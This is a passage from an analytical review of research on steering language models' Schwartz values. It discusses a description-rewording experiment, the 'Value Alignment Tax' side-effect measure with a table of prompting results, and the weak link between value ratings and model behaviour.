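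The rewording experiment is a better test. GPT-4o rewrote the conformity descriptions as things a person does, and the gains became positive in all three models. It also rewrote self-direction descriptions in the opposite way, for instance changing "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me" to a statement that clear personal goals are important. Self-direction's gain then fell in every model, including from 8.7 to 0.3 in Qwen.

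Wording therefore affects how well the training carries over, but it can't be the whole explanation. Security carried over strongly, even though just under half of the security and tradition descriptions use constraint words, almost three times the share for openness (calculated from the printed totals). Rewording the conformity sentences also produced only small gains, equivalent to a shift of one or two percentage points. The rewriting may have altered the value itself, because a sentence about organising or contributing can sound more like benevolence than conformity, and the article describes no human check of the new sentences.

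### Side effects on other values

Weakening one value may change others. For example, lowering stimulation might also lower self-direction, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) offers a way to measure such side effects in models.

The researchers generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, with actions that express or suppress each of 56 specific values, such as creativity, freedom or a varied life. Models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values. The scores reflect judgments about actions, so they don't show what a model would do.

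The researchers tried to suppress stimulation with prompts containing two, four or eight examples of decisions that go against it. The table gives the change in the intended direction, where 0.5 equals one step on the rating scale. (The printed formula would make successful suppression negative, but the article treats positive figures as success, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign.)

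| Model | Two examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.11 | -0.18 | -0.14 |

Three models gave stimulation less weight, by up to about one step. GPT-4o-mini always moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Training Qwen produced smaller changes than prompting it. The changes from training averaged 0.25 across saved versions with supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 with preference training.

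To measure the "tax" in their title, Chen and Shen calculate how each value's score changes from one test case to the next and correlate these changes between values. They then combine the correlations (*R*) into one figure for all ten values:

*system tax = √(sum of all R²) / √10*

For the stimulation prompts, the tax is between 0.10 and 0.14. It must exclude each value's correlation with itself, since including those would make the minimum 1. The remaining 90 correlations are typically a third the size of the tax, or about 0.03 to 0.05. Chen and Shen describe structured trade-offs in which conformity, tradition and security are often the most entangled values. But these correlations are weak on average, and the article doesn't report the tax for shuffled data, which would show how much of it chance alone would produce.

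The tax also doesn't show direction, so it can be high whether self-direction falls along with stimulation or rises as stimulation falls. Chen and Shen define a second measure that would distinguish these cases, the average change in another value divided by the size of the change in the target. If stimulation fell by 0.50 and self-direction by 0.10, self-direction's figure would be -0.20. They don't report this figure for self-direction and never made it a target, so it is still unclear how self-direction responds when stimulation is suppressed.

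### From assigned values to default priorities

The experiments with assigned values aren't evidence that a model with a high default rank for self-direction will be more creative. They state the value in the agent's instructions, which direct its next choice, unlike a questionnaire rating.

Nie and colleagues come closest to connecting ratings with behaviour, because they trained models only on ratings and then observed their verdicts. But larger changes in ratings did not reliably come with larger shifts in verdicts. Qwen had the largest fall in self-direction ratings and the smallest shift in verdicts. The test also offered only three fixed verdicts, so models could not give an original answer.

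A direct test would measure how several models rate the creativity and independence items by default, then give them the same open-ended tasks without any value statement. People who don't know the ratings could judge how original the results are. Liang and colleagues' runs can't serve as this test, because none of the agents were given a values questionnaire, and even the "no values" agents were given an explicit statement about their values.
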